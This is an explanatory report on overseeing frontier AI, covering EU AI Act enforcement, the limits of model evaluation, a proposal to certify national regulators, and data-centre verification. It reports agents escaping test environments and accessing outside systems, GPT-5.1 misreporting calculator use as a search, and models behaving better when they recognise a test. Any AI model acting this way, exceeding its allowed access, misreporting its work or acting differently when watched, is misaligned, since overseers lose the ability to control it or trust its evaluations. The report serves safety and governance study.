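Most of this procedure has not begun. In July 2026 the EU postponed it through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law's preamble attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up the national authorities and assessment bodies. The changes took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, six days before the high-risk rules would have started to apply. The Slovenian regulator AKOS lists the new dates in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, and the dates for frontier models did not change.

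| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for newly released general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office's powers to enforce those duties |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI that produces sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III (previously August 2026) |
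| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products (previously August 2027) |

To relieve the shortage of assessors, the Omnibus lets bodies that already certify products such as medical devices also check the AI requirements, under certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026. This permission expires in January 2028, about six months before the AI requirements for those products apply. The bodies can apply for full designation under the AI Act at any time, and the system will depend on enough of them doing so.

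### Duties for frontier models

The Act calls a model general-purpose if it can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The Commission's working test is whether the model can generate language and was trained using more than 10^23 FLOP (arithmetic operations), according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. The Act presumes that a model trained using more than 10^25 FLOP carries systemic risk, meaning that it could cause serious harm on a large scale.

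A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second and achieves 40% of that in practice would need almost 800 years to reach the threshold of 10^25 operations. Ten thousand such chips would need about 29 days. A regulator can apply this threshold before anyone has tested the model, but better training methods steadily reduce the computing power needed for a given level of ability. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold.

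Developers of models above the line must evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. They must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Most of the detail is in a voluntary code of practice, which ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) summarises. A company that signs the code writes a safety framework with measurable risk tiers, including at least one that none of its models has reached. Before releasing a model, it sends the AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards. It must report within two days any incident that affects critical infrastructure. Companies that do not sign must show by other means that they comply with the Act.

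The report on a model resembles the safety case for a driverless car, but the developer does not have to wait for approval before releasing the model. The developer decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, using criteria it wrote, and the AI Office can object later. This is faster than type approval, and it means that no model on the European market carries a public finding that it is safe.

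### What the AI Office can demand

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to compel the companies to cooperate. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can demand documents and information, obtain access to a model for its own evaluation, require corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million.

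The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Office much more access to a model than an ordinary customer has. The Office may ask for the weights, the source code and the infrastructure that hosts the model. It may also inspect and change the system's state during an interaction, and have every level of access that the developer's employees have. An examiner with this access could test the model without its safety filters, or check whether the version that customers use matches the one in the developer's report.

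The Office may also tell the developer to switch off logging of its access to the model, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. With logs, the developer could see which questions the evaluators asked. It could then correct those particular answers, deliberately or by including the logged questions in its next round of training, without fixing the underlying problem.

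The Commission may appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. Before appointing them, it considers any ownership, staff or funding they share with the developer, and any contracts they have had with the developer over at least the previous 12 months. This could exclude much of the small field of frontier model testers, since many of them occasionally work for the developers.

If the Office finds a serious problem, it can require the developer to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before formal proceedings begin if there is initial evidence of a breach and a risk of serious damage. A recall works best for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, because the developer can cut off European customers. If the public has already downloaded the weights, a recall doesn't remove those copies. The order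 also has no force outside the EU, where the same model may remain on sale.

The Omnibus widened the Office's role. The Office now supervises most AI products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, while national authorities usually supervise products built on another company's model. When a product under the Office's supervision needs an outside conformity assessment, the Commission carries it out. The Commission therefore both assesses these products before sale and enforces the rules afterwards, and most of the companies involved are based in the United States. None of the vehicle treaty's institutions has a comparable position.

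### How the Office has used its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their special duties. The Office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other firms' models. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

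OpenAI and Anthropic received requests after two incidents in the summer of 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). An OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the Office judged these insufficient. Virkkunen said the requests covered security, outside evaluation, and monitoring of how people use the models.

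At a press briefing on 11 September, a Commission spokesman told developers to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By early December, the public record showed requests for information, but no compulsory evaluation, recall or fine.

The incidents also exposed a legal weakness. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) asked whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing. The Act exempts models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research, as the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows, and another clause exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers conclude that the Act did not cover the summer's tests. But the second exemption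 does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, so the Commission could argue that it no longer applies once a test reaches another company's computers. No court has ruled on this. If the lawyers are right, the Office's powers begin only when a model is released, and some of the most dangerous behaviour may occur before then.

Staffing also limits the Office. Before the powers took effect, 40 of its 140 employees worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone. The Office can draw on a panel of independent scientists, which may formally alert it to a dangerous model. The panel held a special meeting about losses of control on 9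 October, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*.

### Recognition abroad and the American arrangement

A testing body outside the EU can do the work of a notified body if it meets equivalent requirements and its country has an agreement with the EU. Under such an agreement, a laboratory in Tokyo, for instance, could issue a certificate under the AI Act, but it would test against the European standard rather than Japanese rules. The EU has similar agreements with several countries for other products. These agreements depend on politics as well as competence. In May 2021 the EU stopped recognising Swiss assessments of new medical devices because talks on a wider treaty with Switzerland had collapsed.

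Frontier models are not certified under the EU AI Act, so there is no certificate to recognise. A developer outside the EU that offers its model in the EU has the same duties as a European developer. It must also appoint a representative in the EU, who keeps its documents and responds to the AI Office.

The United States relies on voluntary commitments. These include the June framework for government access before release and an accord that six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed with the White House in September. In early December the White House published deadlines for the accord. By 31 December each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a plan for technical controls (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Minimum internal standards for those controls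 are due by 31 January 2027.

The auditors have no deadline to finish their work, and a company that misses one of its own dates does not break the law. Each company chooses its auditor, while the European Commission appoints its own experts and checks their ties to the developer. The auditors may still gain early experience inside several leading laboratories, whereas the AI Office has so far mainly sent those laboratories questions by letter. If the auditors published their methods, other governments could use them.

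### What a capability test can prove

An examiner with full access to a frontier model can measure its capabilities or its tendencies. In a capability test, the examiner gives the model a task, such as finding a flaw in banking software. Success shows that the model has the capability, but failure doesn't rule it out, because the examiner may have given the model poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools, and a more skilful user may succeed later. The code of practice therefore directs developers to leave a safety margin.

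Small tests can also miss rare successes. A model that completes a harmful task in 1% of attempts will probably fail all 20 attempts in a test, but someone who makes 500 independent attempts has a 99% chance of at least one success.

The tests used to assess frontier models are becoming too easy for them. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's ability by its time horizon: how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025), Kwa, West and colleagues at METR put the horizon of the best model they tested at about an hour, and found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

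Even at that pace the horizon more than triples in a year. To keep up, examiners need tasks that take an expert days and eventually weeks, and experts willing to attempt them for comparison. Much work of that length, such as designing a research programme, also has no answer that a computer can check. An agreement that fixed its tests in a treaty annex would probably have to replace them before all its members had ratified it.

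### Models that recognise a test

To assess a model's tendencies, the examiner stages a situation and observes what the model does. For example, the model might find a mistake in its own finished work and have a chance to hide it. The examiner then infers that the model will behave the same way in use. Evaluation awareness, the model's ability to recognize that it is being tested, weakens that inference because the model may behave differently during a test, as Volkswagen's engine software did during exhaust tests.

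Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts of both kinds from 61 sources and asked models to estimate how likely each was to be a test. When comparing a test with a sample of real use, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would give the test the higher estimate 83% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Human raters reached 92%. Both did better on transcripts of agents at work than on ordinary conversations, which is a concern because agents can do more damage.

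A model's ability to recognise a test matters only if it changes the model's behaviour. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a study by OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about rules against deception before acting, and covert misconduct in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation looked like a test. Misconduct fell when the researchers increased this awareness and rose when they reduced it. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising that they were being tested.

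By early 2026 this was already hindering formal assessments. Apollo Research tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and found that its outputs very often mentioned that it was being tested. Apollo gave no formal verdict because it did not expect to learn much about the model's conduct without substantial further experiments. Anthropic disclosed this in February 2026 in the system card, the report a developer publishes on a model's tests and risks.

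Comparisons between models also become less reliable. If a new model scores the same as its predecessor on tests for misconduct but recognises more of them as tests, its score is weaker evidence of good behaviour, and it may behave slightly worse than its predecessor in use.

Under the road-test arithmetic from the previous section, an examiner who sees no misbehaviour in 1,000 independent staged situations can normally conclude with 95% confidence that the model's true rate of misbehaviour is below 3 in 1,000. But if the model recognised 900 of those situations as tests and would have behaved well in them regardless, only the other 100 provide evidence, and the bound rises to 3 in 100. In practice, nobody knows how many situations to exclude, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it or may call a real situation a test.

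An assessment can also make a model look worse than it is, because a model that takes a scenario for fiction may assume that nobody can be harmed and so behave worse than it would with real people.

### Realistic tests, model internals and monitoring

One remedy is to make tests harder to distinguish from real use. In December 2025 OpenAI described a method called production evaluations. Its researchers took past ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, deleted the final answer and had a new model write another. Because the conversations were real, the model mentioned tests about as rarely as in ordinary use. The researchers found that GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while presenting the result as a search, a behavior that a flaw in training had rewarded.

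An outside examiner would need the developer's customer records to repeat this, and old conversations contain few examples of what people will attempt with a more capable model. Agents are harder to test because the tests need websites, files and other computers. Simulated ones may look fake to the agent, and real ones can involve people who never agreed to take part. In the incidents of summer 2026, agents under test reached other people's systems.

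Researchers can also examine a model's internal workings, which is why the AI Office's right to demand the weights is important. A model represents a prompt as patterns of numbers, and some patterns are active when it treats the prompt as a test. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reported that the model's responses mentioned the possibility of a test in about 13% of conversations with an automated tester. When the company's researchers suppressed the related patterns, misbehaviour increased in some cases, which suggests that the ordinary tests had made the model look somewhat better behaved than it was.

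Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled experiment in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*. They trained a model to add certain labels to computer code during tests and to leave them out in normal use. By altering the model's internal patterns, they got it to behave as in normal use even when the prompt contained a clear sign of a test. The researchers knew which habit to look for because they had trained the model to have it. An examiner with an unfamiliar model lacks that knowledge and cannot be sure of having suppressed every pattern that matters.

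Monitoring in use avoids the problem of imitation. If a model does something dangerous once in a million requests, a test of 10,000 requests has a 1% chance of catching it, while a service that handles 100 million requests a day would produce about 100 cases daily. Under the code of practice, developers should collect user reports, keep privacy-preserving logs and give independent evaluators free access to their most advanced models, including versions with few safeguards. Evaluators who act in good faith may normally publish within 30 working days.

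The drawback is that people are already exposed when the evidence arrives, as with driverless cars. The developer also holds most of the records, so the AI Office has to know what to ask for. A developer that has published its weights cannot monitor the copies on other people's machines, so the Office must rely on incident reports from whoever is running them.

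## A proposal to certify states instead of AI systems

The European Commission can demand a developer's weights because the developer wants to sell in Europe. A worldwide body would have less leverage, and few governments would let foreign inspectors study their leading companies' models. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) therefore proposes that national regulators examine the models and that an international body audit the regulators. A state that failed its audit would lose trade in AI with the other states. The paper calls this jurisdictional certification and models it on arrangements in aviation, shipping and finance.

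### Standards, audits and trade bans

A group of states would found an International AI Organization (IAIO), which would write minimum standards with national regulators. Its auditors would check that a state had put the standards into law and that its authorities could enforce them. The second check is needed because a state can pass a law without hiring inspectors to enforce it.

In the proposal's example, a certified state would license frontier models, the firms that train them and large data centres. Before using more than 10^24 FLOP to train a model, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, a developer would describe its data, training method and hardware to the regulator. Data centres with more than about 1,000 AI chips would have to turn away unlicensed firms and report customers who train frontier models.

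Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and could also stop exporting chips and models to those states. If Chile failed its audit, a Chilean company could still sell its translation software at home, but a German company could not buy it, or buy Chilean mining equipment designed with Chilean AI. Customs officers cannot tell from a finished machine which software its designers used, so importers would need records from every supplier. The paper acknowledges that software is harder to control than physical goods.

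A state could also lose its own certificate by failing to enforce the bans. Imposing ordinary sanctions costs a government money, so each would rather leave the job to others. Under this rule, a government that did nothing would risk its own market access. The authors warn that such a strict agreement would be harder to launch. If one large market left, the remaining members would have to stop trading with it, and some might leave too.

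The bans would also have to survive a challenge under world trade law. The authors argue that the rules allow restrictions for safety or essential security, as long as the restrictions do not discriminate arbitrarily. Their argument is weakest for a harmless product that members ban only because of how its country of origin regulates AI.

### Why audit the regulator

The main reason for the proposal is secrecy. Examining a frontier model can require knowledge of how the developer trained it, and an international inspector could pass that knowledge to a rival or lose it to hackers. If only the home regulator inspects the company, fewer secrets cross borders. A national regulator can also order a correction at once, whereas the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, has to refer violations to the Security Council. Small states that cannot afford a regulator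 could ask the IAIO to monitor their companies.

To support that last idea, the authors cite Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who compared nuclear inspections to lift inspections. He said a lift's inspection sign would be less credible if it said the building's owner had done the inspecting. The comparison also counts against the plan, because the countries with the most advanced laboratories would inspect those laboratories themselves. If the national examiner was lenient with a company, or a model behaved well only because it recognised the test, the IAIO's auditors would be unlikely to find out from the regulator's files.

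Secrecy also makes the standards harder to write. Suppose a laboratory finds a way to train equally capable models with a tenth of the computing power. A model that once needed 10^24 FLOP now needs 10^23 and no longer requires a licence. The IAIO should lower its threshold, but the laboratory's government may not want to reveal the discovery. The authors suggest that the IAIO could consider a standard that a state recommends without explaining why, though they expect other members to find such a recommendation less persuasive.

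### Later versions and rival designs

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) lists certifying national regulators among the usual proposals for international AI institutions. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) argues for a stricter version, in which an international agency would monitor companies and data centres directly and only states with a certified regulatory regime could import advanced chips. Belfield points out that the IAEA is backed by a non-proliferation treaty, unlike the international bodies for aviation, shipping and finance. His scheme assumes that frontier training will continue to need enormous, visible facilities, and he concedes that the case for it would weaken if better algorithms made such facilities unnecessary.

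*Certified Safe* (2024) describes the opposite approach, in which a US regulator certifies each model and must approve it at every stage from the first idea to its release. The two designs are compatible, since the IAIO could certify a country for having such a regulator. The United States does not have one. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) lists two federal proposals, a discussion draft from June and a bill from July, that would require audits of frontier developers or their models twice a year. Neither had become law by December, so an IAIO auditor assessing the United States would find mostly voluntary arrangements.

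Researchers have meanwhile begun to grade governments without any treaty, and a poor grade carries no trade penalty. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) places a government in the top tier only if it has rules for AI agents and has taken regulatory action on them. A separate category covers recognition of certificates, joint investigations with other countries and rulings on foreign AI providers.

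### Thailand's red flag

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well states oversee aviation safety. It cannot ground aircraft, but it publishes its findings, and national authorities decide which airlines to let in.

ICAO audited Thailand in January 2015. The country scored below the global average in all eight areas for which ICAO publishes scores (Creedy, 2017, *Thailand expects aviation boost after removal of safety "red flag"*). The most serious findings mainly concerned how Thailand's regulator issued air operator certificates, the licences that airlines need to carry passengers. The regulator missed a deadline to fix the problems, and on 18 June 2015 ICAO put a red flag beside Thailand's name on its website.

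Thai airlines could then keep flying their existing international routes but could not add new ones, as Oman Observer's *Thai airline shares jump as UN agency lifts ‘red flag’* (2017) reported. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which makes its own assessments of foreign regulators, then downgraded Thailand, which kept Thai carriers out of the United States, according to AviationPros' *ICAO Lifts Thailand Significant Safety Concern* (2017). The restrictions applied to all Thai airlines, however well run, because the fault lay with the regulator.

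Thailand split its aviation department into three bodies and opened a new regulator in October 2015. Experts from the United Kingdom, France, Japan and the EU helped the regulator, which re-examined the country's airlines one by one and had issued new certificates to 11 of them by October 2017. CAAT's *Thailand red flag lifted* (2017), the regulator's own account, says that ICAO's auditors returned for a week in September 2017 to check the corrections to 33 safety concerns, and visited two of the recertified airlines. ICAO removed the red flag on 6 October, almost 28 months after imposing it, and shares in Thai airlines rose sharply.

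Here the mechanism worked as Trager and colleagues hope. ICAO acted on evidence of weak oversight, without waiting for a crash, and the threat to trade pushed a government into reforms it had put off. But Thailand had a large tourist industry to protect, and its regulator let the auditors in and had files in which they could find the faults. ICAO's clearance alone did not bring back full access, since the FAA did not restore Thailand's top rating until April 2025.

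### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, and other countries' authorities relied heavily on its work. A 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and another crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Before both crashes, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down in response to a false reading from a single sensor.

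China grounded its 737 MAX fleet on 11 March. The same day, the FAA told other authorities that it still considered the aircraft airworthy, but the United Kingdom and the EU closed their airspace to it on 12 March. When the FAA grounded it on 13 March, most other large aviation markets had already done so.

A review by the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities concluded in October 2019 that the FAA had not adequately understood the software, partly because Boeing had spread its description across different documents. Boeing employees had also done much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf. ICAO had raised no red flag over the United States. Its audits cover a regulator's laws, staff and procedures, and the FAA was well supplied with all three. An IAIO audit might likewise find nothing wrong with a national AI regulator that had misjudged a dangerous model.

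Defenders of the plan can also point to this episode, because foreign governments stopped relying on the world's most influential aviation regulator within three days, without needing ICAO's permission. They also decided separately when to let the aircraft fly again. The FAA cleared it in November 2020, the EU cleared it in January 2021 after its own review, and Chinese airlines resumed flying it only in January 2023. But two similar crashes within five months had left little doubt about the danger. Harm from an AI model may be slower and easier to dispute, and a government can see an aircraft enter its airspace more easily than it can tell which model a foreign website uses.

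### How finance lists states

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989, sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. Assessors from other countries check whether a state's laws meet 40 recommendations and whether its measures achieve 11 outcomes. FATF puts states with serious weaknesses on its grey list and agrees on an action plan with each. The worst cases go on a black list.

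Much of the cost of listing comes from banks. Each time the lists change, governments notify their financial firms. HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026), for example, covers the extra checks that British firms must make on new and existing customers in high-risk countries. A bank may close the account of a customer who has done nothing wrong because the checks cost more than the customer is worth. In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduces the flow of foreign capital into a country by an average of 7.6% of its annual output. The estimate is uncertain because countries often have other economic troubles when FATF lists them.

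FATF put Monaco on its grey list in June 2024. Two years later it gave Monaco's reforms preliminary approval, subject to an on-site check (Tanti, 2026, *Monaco clears major hurdle in bid to exit FATF grey list*). FATF removed Monaco from the list on 30 October 2026, together with Bulgaria, Ivory Coast and the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

Trager and colleagues cite the rise in compliance with FATF's recommendations, from 36% of countries in 2012 to 76% in 2022, but add that nobody can easily measure whether money laundering has fallen. Listing has achieved little against governments that accept isolation. Iran, North Korea and Myanmar were still on the black list in October 2026, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026), and Myanmar had been there for four years.

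### A state too large to exclude

In FATF's latest evaluation of the United States, which followed a visit in March 2026, the assessors gave the country the lowest of four ratings for its efforts to establish who really owns companies. FATF then placed it under enhanced follow-up, which means closer reporting (both findings are in Pycraft (2026), *FATF US evaluation 2026*). One low rating does not put a country on the grey list, so the country's absence from the list doesn't prove favouritism. But a grey-listing of the United States would be hard to enforce, since few banks could afford to treat American customers as a special risk.

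An IAIO would have a more severe version of the same problem. If the United States failed an audit, the other members would have to give up American models and every imported product that depended on them, while American companies could keep serving a huge home market. Stopping chip exports would not threaten the United States, because its companies design most of the chips.

The proposal would give the leading AI states a reason to join from the start by letting them help write the standards, and it could guarantee them seats on the board. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest starting with a few major players, whose trade rules would then draw in others. That could work on most countries if the United States and China were both founders. If only one of them joined, the trade bans would divide the market into two blocs, and the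 other country could go on using uncertified systems.

### Secret government projects

The plan excludes AI that a state builds under its own authority for military or intelligence purposes. A certified state could therefore run a dangerous model in a defence ministry's data centre without breaching any IAIO standard, and it might label a company's project as military to avoid audits. Outsiders may not know which rules apply to such systems. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) leaves out defence because governments often do not publish their defence rules, and outsiders cannot tell whether a rule is unpublished or does not exist.

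Civilian projects can be secret too. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) lists covert software development and concealed training among the obstacles to any AI treaty. Wasil and colleagues recall that the Soviet Union, while party to a treaty without inspections, secretly developed biological weapons until defectors exposed the programme. An auditor who examines only the regulator's records could easily miss a secret project.

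Trager and colleagues reply that companies do most frontier development. In 2022 the US government invested about $3 billion in AI and American firms about $47 billion. Trager and colleagues also expect military arms control to take much longer, and they think civilian rules could improve military AI indirectly, because military systems often rely on civilian technology. These are good reasons to start with civilian AI, but other states would still have no remedy against a government that uses an uncertified military system.

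### Models that anyone can download

A trade ban works best when a product has a seller and crosses a border where someone can stop it, but published model weights can spread without a seller or a border check. Trager and colleagues note that running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so many more people can use a copied model than could have built it.

If a developer in an uncertified state publishes a model, members can forbid their companies to build products on it and tell licensed data centres to refuse it, though a user with 50 chips would still be well below the proposal's example threshold of 1,000. If the developer is in a certified state, the regulator can refuse permission before release, and the authors want licences to include protection against unauthorised copying. But a single lenient regulator could allow a release that spreads everywhere, and withdrawing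 that state's certificate afterwards would come too late. The authors find some hope in the great powers' shared interest in keeping small groups from gaining dangerous capabilities through open models.

### Pressure on the auditors

Governments run FATF, and their disputes with each other carry over into its work. In 2021 India's foreign minister told members of his party that their government's efforts had kept Pakistan on the grey list. FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but has not put Russia on its grey list or its black list despite repeated Ukrainian requests. Lobbying by a rival state makes a listing easier to dismiss, even when the listing is deserved.

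Trager and colleagues suggest protecting the IAIO by setting it up outside the UN, as an independent non-profit organisation or a partnership between governments and private bodies. Its board would include technical experts, civil society groups, and states with and without frontier laboratories. The guaranteed seats might persuade the leading AI states to join, but would also give those states influence over their own audits.

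A government that distrusted an IAIO certificate could make its own assessment, as the FAA does in aviation. According to the proposal, this could be useful where a state has technical knowledge it will not share with the IAIO, but the IAIO's certificate would be worth less if leading states made their own inspections of foreign companies a condition of trade.

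## Checking which model a data centre is running

To establish which model a data centre is running, someone has to collect evidence from the machines or from the people who work with them, because a regulator cannot tell from its files.

Suppose a state declares a data centre and reports that it runs one certified model and nothing else. An inspector must check both that the outputs came from the certified weights and that the chips did no other work on a scale that matters. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, treat these as separate problems. They consider only large operations, with thousands of AI chips in use for months, and assume that a government, its cloud companies and its chip makers may all be working together to deceive the inspector.

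Most proposals start from the hardware. The United Nations science brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls computing power one of the most promising points at which to check what developers do. Someone can carry a model's weights out of a building on a few drives, but the chips needed to serve millions of users fill large halls and use a great deal of electricity.

### Six layers of evidence

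Baker and colleagues reviewed earlier proposals, interviewed 18 experts and described six layers of verification. Each layer could in principle support a complete check, so a state that wanted to cheat would have to defeat every layer in use at the same time.

| Layer | What it observes | What it may expose | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The code, weights and data that a chip processes | All of these, if the security fails | On sale in some form, but probably not secure against a state |
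| Network taps | Data moving between chips or servers | Prompts, answers and parts of the model | Analysis unsolved; the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other physical sensors | Electricity use, temperature, electromagnetic signals | Little by themselves | Simple sensors exist; interpreting them is hard |
| Whistleblower programmes | What employees choose to report | Business secrets, if reports go beyond agreed limits | Could start soon; reliability unclear |
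| Interviews with staff | What employees reveal, including by contradicting each other | Business secrets, depending on the questions | Could start soon; reliability unclear |
| National intelligence | Whatever agents, intercepts and hacking turn up | Anything the agency obtains | In use already; other countries cannot easily check the findings |

The most direct evidence comes from attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about which software it is running. Secure boot lets the chip start only with approved system software. That software can record which weights the chip loads and which outputs it produces, and the chip signs the record with a secret key stored inside it. An inspector with the matching public key can check the signature from anywhere. The chip would also need to keep a secure count of the records it has issued, so that the operator could not delete any without being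 noticed.

A related feature, Confidential Computing, keeps data encrypted so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. The UK's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to run confidential safety tests. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests using it to show that the code and weights evaluated are the same as those deployed. This would prevent a developer from submitting one model for testing and serving another, though a single model could still behave differently when it recognises a test.

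Both teams think today's chips probably could not withstand an attack by a determined state. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered during 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of these features, and in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a highly certified Intel security module. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after production, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The two sides would also have to trust whoever made the chips. An American inspector has little reason to believe a signature from a chip designed in China, and a Chinese inspector has little reason to believe one from an Nvidia chip.

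Inspectors can add taps and sensors to existing data centres, and both sides can first take sample devices apart to look for hidden functions. But these devices observe the chips only from outside. A tap on the links between individual chips would have to handle about a terabyte a second, and installing it would require altering some of the most advanced parts of the machine. Taps between servers handle perhaps a tenth of that, but they miss the data exchanged between chips in the same server. Encryption can also make intercepted traffic unreadable unless the operator shares the keys in some protected way.

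The methods that rely on people need no new technology. OpenAI credited 287 contributors for GPT-4, Meta 529 for Llama 3 and Google 1,254 for Gemini, and any of these contributors might notice that an official declaration was false. Baker and colleagues suggest that employees regularly visit an office that the inspectors control, each for the same length of time, so that the employer cannot tell who made a report. They advise against developing better lie detectors for interviews, because governments could abuse them. These methods work less well when only a few loyal people know the secret, and fewer people will need to know as AI agents take over engineering work.

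Political demand for such tools has grown. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (Amodo) reports that on 28 July 2026 leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In November, twelve Chinese and Western researchers described three complementary approaches in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), namely oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Interviews and whistleblowing seem to fall roughly under oversight, cryptographic proofs under proof, and taps, sensors and chip features under infrastructure. The joint authorship is valuable because most earlier proposals were Western guesses about what China might accept. The group found that the methods vary in maturity and that acceptable arrangements will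 need more research, testing and contact with authorities and industry in both countries.

### One check from start to finish

Suppose a data centre sells access to a certified model, and an inspector wants to know whether last week's answers came from that model. The procedure below combines the re-running that Baker and colleagues describe with the design in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft about monitoring between rival states.

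1. **Commit to the weights.** Before certification, the developer runs the weights file through a cryptographic hash, the calculation that produces its short digital fingerprint. The certificate records the fingerprint. Nobody can work back from it to the weights, and constructing a different file with the same fingerprint is impractical.
2. **Record the traffic.** Taps in the data centre copy the prompts and answers that pass through the cables. They hash each stretch of traffic, sign the hashes and send only those to the inspector. The operator stores the traffic itself.
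3. **Pick a random sample.** The inspector chooses some of the hashes. The operator brings the corresponding traffic into a sealed room, together with the weights, and machines there recompute the hashes of both. If the operator has altered a record or brought a different model, the hashes will not match.
4. **Re-run the sample.** The machines in the room feed the recorded prompts to the certified weights, with the same settings as before.
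5. **Compare.** The machines compare the new results with the recorded answers, and only a finding in an agreed format leaves the room, for example that 298 of 300 answers matched.

The inspector must receive the hashes before choosing the sample, because an operator who knew in advance which answers would be checked could use the certified model for those and something else for the rest. *Sable* (2026), a paper on cryptographic proofs, says the list of certified fingerprints must never come from the company running the server, since the company could then choose fingerprints that match whatever it runs.

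Storing the text costs very little. Baker and colleagues calculate that processing a byte with a 70-billion-parameter model costs about 5,000 times as much as storing it for a month. Protecting privacy is harder, because the prompts may include medical records or government secrets, and some customers pay for a service that keeps no records. The operator could delete records after a few days if no discrepancy turns up, or large customers could store their own. Baker and colleagues also consider exempting small customers, who are so numerous that large-scale collusion would be difficult, but this would make the check less precise.

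The sealed room must satisfy two parties who distrust each other. In one arrangement that Baker and colleagues describe, the inspector supplies and guards the machines while the operator guards the walls and exits, so that only the agreed amount of information gets out. The working draft goes further and assumes that neither side will ever trust a chip made by the other, so each side would bring its own machines, which would repeat the same calculation and cross-check the results.

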